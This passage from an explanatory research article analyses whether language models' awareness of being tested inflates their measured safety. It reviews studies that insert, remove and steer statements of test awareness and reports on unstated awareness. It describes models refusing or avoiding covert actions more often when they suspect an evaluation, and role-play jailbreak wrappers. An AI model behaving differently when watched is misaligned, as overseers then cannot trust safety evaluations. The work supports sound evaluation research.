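Vig and colleagues point out that a language model can be run on the treated input with the mediator set to its untreated value. This removes the main difficulty of mediation studies with people.

Imai and colleagues also assume that the outcome depends only on the mediator's value and not on how that value arose. This holds for a complete set of activations at one layer, because the later layers receive only those activations. The assumption is less safe when the mediator is a broad category such as "a risk list". The same generic list inserted by an experimenter in every run may have less effect than a list the agent would have written for the task.

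A harder problem is that the intervention may create a combination of activations that ordinary text never produces. For example, one attention head may have its activations for "man" while the rest of the model has its activations for "nurse", and the later layers then process this mixture. The measured effect is real, but it may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary sentences. The Llama steering vector that was 26 times as long as the natural change in activations is an extreme case. Copying activations from real prompts avoids values of that size, but not unusual combinations of values. Random-vector controls are useful too, and repeating the test with another kind of corruption can show whether the result depends on the noise.

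Other parts of the model may also compensate for a change. Suppose two components each carry enough information to produce the answer "Rome", which has a probability of 80 per cent in the clean run and 10 per cent in the corrupted run. Restoring either component in the corrupted run brings the probability back to 80 per cent, so each appears to carry the whole effect. But if the researcher puts one component's corrupted activation into the clean run, the other still supplies the answer and the probability stays at 80 per cent, so each appears to carry none of the effect. This is an extreme form of the dependence on order in the reminder example. Patching in both directions, and patching the two components together, would reveal the compensation.

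Agents can compensate in text as well. If an experimenter removes the risk list but leaves the reminder, the agent may write another list a few steps later. The experimenter would then count the run as having no list, even though the agent had one when it mattered, and would overestimate the reminder's direct effect. The experimenter therefore has to check the mediator throughout the run, not only at the point of the edit.

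## Does awareness of being tested carry the effect on safety behaviour?

Training or a new prompt can make a language model act more safely in a test and also make it more likely to recognise the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, a term that describes how a model responds to signs of a test and does not imply consciousness. Recognition is a possible mediator, meaning that the intervention may make the model act more safely partly by making it more likely to recognise the test. If so, part of the improvement will be missing in ordinary use.

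Suppose a developer trains an agent and gets these invented results in a safety test.

| | Runs in which the agent recognises the test | Harmful actions if it does | Harmful actions if it does not | Harmful actions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| After training | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% |

The overall rate falls by 14 points, and recognition accounts for 6 to 10 of those points, depending on the order in which the developer counts the two changes. If recognition itself makes the agent safer, a trained agent that never suspects a test in ordinary use will act harmfully in 20 per cent of cases. That is nearly twice the 11 per cent in the test, but lower than the 30 per cent expected without training.

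Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so most count statements in its written reasoning that it is probably being tested. These statements are called verbalised evaluation awareness.

### Runs with and without a statement

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, Aranguri and Bloom argue that awareness of being tested substantially affects safety behaviour. Bharadwaj and Kirk summarise the study's main result in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026). Models expressed this awareness in about 3 to 6 per cent of runs on safety tests, and they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs.

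Even if the statements caused the whole difference, they would raise the average refusal rate by at most about 1 percentage point (6 per cent of 18). The effect can be much larger on particular requests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) uses 55 harmful requests selected because they led Qwen3-32B to state awareness unusually often. The model did so in a third of runs, and it refused in about 62 per cent of those runs, compared with 34.7 per cent of the others. On these requests, the statements could account for about 9 points of the average refusal rate.

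Such comparisons may exaggerate the effect, because requests that prompt a statement about being tested are often ones that a model would refuse anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared runs on the same request, using versions of OLMo 3 saved at different stages of training. The difference in refusals varied greatly between versions. This method still leaves a problem, because a run may happen to begin with a long discussion of how harmful the request is, which may lead to both a statement and a refusal.

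There is stronger evidence that training makes statements of test awareness more common. OLMo 3.1 differs from OLMo 3 only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it makes these statements about twice as often. But this increase need not mean that the model has become better at recognising tests. OLMo may have learned to make such statements partly by imitation, because an earlier stage of its training used example answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21 per cent of those that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined contained one.

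### Adding and removing statements

As with the risk lists, researchers can set this mediator by editing text. They stop a model partway through its reasoning, add or delete a statement of awareness, and let the model continue.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) examined this effect in anti-scheming training, which OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research developed together. The training teaches models to reason from written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes counterfactual tests from that study in which reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent. Schoen and colleagues also found that models mentioned being tested more often as reinforcement learning progressed, even when the training targeted only capabilities. Some of the measured benefit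 of anti-scheming training may therefore come from models' awareness of being tested.

Aranguri and Bloom let the model Kimi K2.5 continue from just before and just after a statement of awareness of being tested, and found a causal effect on refusals. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, the statement itself caused the change in behaviour.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. They inserted and removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of eight open-weight models, using four benchmarks that covered safety, alignment, dilemmas and political opinions. On a standard scale where 0.1 counts as a small effect, insertions had an effect of at most 0.06 and removals at most 0.12. When the models stated awareness without any editing, their answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points.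 These figures are taken from Jonnalagadda (2026), *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

Researchers can also use the prompt to make models more likely to recognise a test. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models 313 harmful requests, each wrapped in a role-play designed to get past safety training. In some conditions, the prompt described the test in full or included records of the model's five most recent test questions. In another, it included the records but falsely indicated that no test was taking place. The table shows the percentage of safe answers and, in brackets, the percentage of runs in which the model mentioned a test.

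| Prompt | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about a test | 9 (12) | 1 (6) | 3 (0) |
| Full description of the test | 40 (43) | 34 (80) | 78 (74) |
| Records of recent test questions | 58 (60) | 7 (92) | 92 (97) |
| Records and a false denial | 20 (21) | 2 (7) | 72 (6) |

In QwQ-32B, safe answers and mentions of a test rose and fell together, as they would if recognising the test caused the safe answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a test in 92 per cent of runs with the records but answered safely in only 7 per cent. In Mistral Large, the false denial almost eliminated mentions of a test, yet 72 per cent of answers were still safe. Mentioning a test was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a safe answer.

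The prompts could also have affected behaviour in other ways. The full description included what the test was about and how it would be scored, which could encourage refusals even if awareness of being tested had no effect. The records may have included the model's earlier refusals, which it could then imitate.

Jonnalagadda tried to isolate the part of a prompt's effect that passes through the model's written statements that it is being tested. The system prompt announced an evaluation and said that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. On some requests, the model stated that it was being tested only when the prompt included this announcement. Jonnalagadda compared the change in refusals on those requests with the change on requests where the model made no such statement with or without the announcement.

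For Qwen3-235B, the difference was 22.2 percentage points (interval 1.4 to 42.9) on the first set of requests and −1.7 points (−17.5 to 13.9) in a preregistered replication with new requests. The original finding therefore did not replicate, although a moderate effect remains possible.

The announcement also changed behaviour on requests where the model made no statement. In the replication, Qwen's refusal rate on these requests rose by 21.7 points (9.8 to 33.7). In a separate sample, Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell by 33.9 points (23.1 to 44.6). Jonnalagadda suggests that Opus may have treated the mention of deployment as a cue to comply, but a later experiment that tested each part of the announcement separately did not show that any single part caused the effect.

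These estimates of the direct effect are less certain than their intervals suggest. In another run with 125 safety requests, the same announcement left Opus's refusal rate unchanged (interval −10.4 to 12.8 points), and on a later set of requests the rate fell by only 6.7 points. Jonnalagadda's rule for counting statements was also strict, and the types it included made up only about 61 of the 105 genuine statements in a hand-labelled sample. Some requests classified as having no statement may therefore have had one, which would make the direct effect look larger and the indirect effect smaller.

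### Dividing up the refusals of one model

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, changed neuron activity in QwQ-32B instead of editing its text. They identified neurons whose activity differed between sentences that stated awareness of being tested and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed those neurons at their average level in the other sentences. Statements of awareness almost disappeared, and the model refused less often.

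The lost statements could not explain all of this. On questions where the model made no statement with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 of these neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 54.5 per cent. Most of the fall therefore depended on the choice of neurons, although about a fifth of it might have come from disturbing any neurons in those layers.

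Feng and colleagues considered three ways the intervention could reduce refusals. It removes written statements of awareness, it may weaken awareness that the model does not state, and it may reduce refusals directly because the same neurons also make the model more likely to refuse. To separate these, they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that points in the direction associated with refusal. Statements of awareness remained rare, but some refusals returned.

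The component shared with refusal accounted for 48 to 57 per cent of the fall, depending on the number of neurons fixed. The missing statements accounted for 4 to 10 per cent, with intervals that included zero. The remaining 39 to 47 per cent is an upper limit for the effect of unstated awareness, because it also includes the effects of every other internal change the intervention caused.

Written statements of awareness account for a small share of the average effect partly because they are rare, though they can have a large effect in the runs that contain them. For example, if a model states awareness in a tenth of runs, and removing the statement makes refusal 20 percentage points less likely in those runs, the average refusal rate would fall by only 2 points.

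The result for the shared component matters more widely because many researchers use activation steering to reduce awareness of being tested. If a steering vector also contains a component that affects refusal, it can make a model refuse less often without changing whether the model recognises the test. In that case, a fall in refusals after steering is not evidence that awareness caused the refusals.

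### Awareness without a statement

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. If so, the written statement mediates only part of the effect of awareness, and removing the statement leaves the rest in place.

Heidari and colleagues compared what six open-weight models wrote about being tested with an internal measure of their awareness. They used a probe, which scores a model's activations by how far they point in a direction associated with tests. At the best layer in each model, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random message from a real user more than 70 per cent of the time. But across 1,000 prompts, the probe's scores correlated only weakly with the strength of the stated awareness, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

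This is only weak evidence of hidden awareness. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs scored zero for stated awareness, which left little variation for the probe to predict. All 1,000 prompts came from a single honesty benchmark, so the probe had to distinguish between tests rather than separate tests from ordinary conversations. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was no greater than for random directions. The probe may be a poor measure of whether a model recognises an individual prompt as a test.

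The count of statements is also unreliable because it depends on how the outputs are graded. Heidari and colleagues had a language model grade the outputs from 0 to 3, then again from 0 to 100. For the fine-tuned OLMo models, about 3 to 6 per cent of outputs scored above zero on the first scale and about 57 to 67 per cent on the second. An estimate of how much of an effect passes through stated awareness could therefore change greatly with the grader's instructions.

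Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to show a harmless habit when it recognises a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use Python type hints, which label the kind of data a piece of code expects, more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones. They then resampled parts of the reasoning until they detected no statements about being tested. One model, based on Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3.5, the gap was 65.3 points.

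Removing every detected statement of awareness therefore does not guarantee that a model will behave as it would in deployment. But these models learned the habit through special training, which may have linked signs of a test to type hints without any reasoning in between. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* reports that similar models stated nearly all of their awareness by default, but could have substantial unstated awareness when they had to answer without reasoning first. How much awareness goes unstated seems to depend on how a model was trained and whether it reasons before it answers.

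Heidari and colleagues report that Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without stating that they were being tested. They may have recognised the tests silently, or they may have learned what evaluators want and applied it everywhere. Testing the models on harmful requests disguised as ordinary use would help distinguish these explanations, because the improvement should shrink only if it depended on recognising the tests.

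### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because models express different kinds of awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri separated statements about being tested for capabilities, such as following instructions, from statements about being tested for safety, such as willingness to refuse. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B refused the 55 selected requests.

| Statement in the reasoning | Refusals |
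|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Test of capabilities | 42.6% |
| Test of safety | 79.8% |
| Test of both | 54.1% |
| Test of an unspecified kind | 77.2% |

A model has a reason to complete a task if it suspects a test of its capabilities, but a reason to refuse if it suspects a safety test. To check that statements of such suspicions had a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted them into runs that originally had none. The model complied 21.9 percentage points more often after a sentence about following complex instructions than after one about its ability to refuse. One passage of the paper reverses the signs of the individual sentences' effects, but the abstract and discussion both report more compliance after the sentence about instructions.

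If capability statements lower refusals and safety statements raise them, a study that mixes the two could find almost no average effect. Zhuang and Aranguri cannot show whether this happens, because they compared each sentence with a generic statement of being tested rather than with no statement.

Models also differ in what they do after a researcher removes a statement. When Zhuang and Aranguri restarted Qwen3-32B from just before a statement, it made the same kind of statement again in 66 per cent of continuations. If two thirds of runs restore the statement, a true effect of 12 points will look like about 4. The same problem arises when an agent rewrites a deleted risk list. Kimi K2.5 did not show this pattern, which may partly explain why the statement had a clear effect in that model.

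Even without these complications, the main designs estimate different effects.

| Design | Effect it estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing runs with and without a natural statement | None directly, only an association | The request or earlier reasoning may cause both the statement and the refusal |
| Inserting a statement | The effect of the text in runs that lacked it | The earlier reasoning may not fit the new sentence |
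| Removing a statement | The effect of the text in runs that had it | Unstated awareness remains, and the statement may return |
| Steering or fixing neurons | The joint effect on statements, unstated awareness and anything else the intervention changes | The intervention may affect refusal directly |
| Announcing a test | The total effect of the announcement | The announcement may also convey what the tester wants |

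Knecht and colleagues could therefore be right that written statements usually have little effect, even if awareness as a whole has a large one. Inserting a sentence may change the text without changing what the model had already inferred about its situation. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri measured how likely a model was to write such a sentence at different points in its reasoning. Heidari and colleagues note that the signal was present before the reasoning began, which suggests that the prompt largely determines whether a statement will appear.

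The studies also measured different outcomes. Schoen and colleagues measured covert actions by agents, Aranguri and Bloom measured refusals, and Knecht and colleagues included political opinions. A model that avoids covert actions when it suspects a test may not change its opinions. Awareness also does not always make a model safer. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) note in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it infers that the request has no real consequences.

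### Corrections in safety tests

Laboratories have had to deal with models' awareness of being tested before researchers could agree on its effects. The review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated such awareness in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from an Anthropic system card (a developer's published report on a model's safety tests) in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model stated awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

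One way to correct for test awareness is to steer the model away from it and repeat the test. Zhuang and Aranguri cite Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as examples. If the steered model behaves worse, the ordinary test may have overstated its safety. But the steering may also have weakened refusal directly, as the neuron intervention did in QwQ-32B. Zhuang and Aranguri also mention work by Read and colleagues (2026) in which unrelated control vectors sometimes matched vectors built to suppress awareness. A laboratory therefore needs to report results for control vectors too and check whether preserving the refusal component changes the outcome.

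Counting the remaining statements of test awareness is not enough to check the correction. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B away from awareness, the share of statements that did not specify a kind of test rose from 18.5 to 41.9 per cent, while the share about safety alone fell only from 43.9 to 37.7 per cent. A laboratory that reported only the total would not show whether it had suppressed the statements most closely associated with refusal. The review also describes test-aware behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Mythos that left no trace in the model's reasoning, so counting statements could not detect it.

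Another approach is to change the test so that models are less likely to recognise it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the scenario. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. But such instructions may also affect behaviour directly, so a laboratory that removes them should run the same comparison on a model that shows no awareness with or without them. Any change in that model's behaviour is more likely to come from the instructions themselves.
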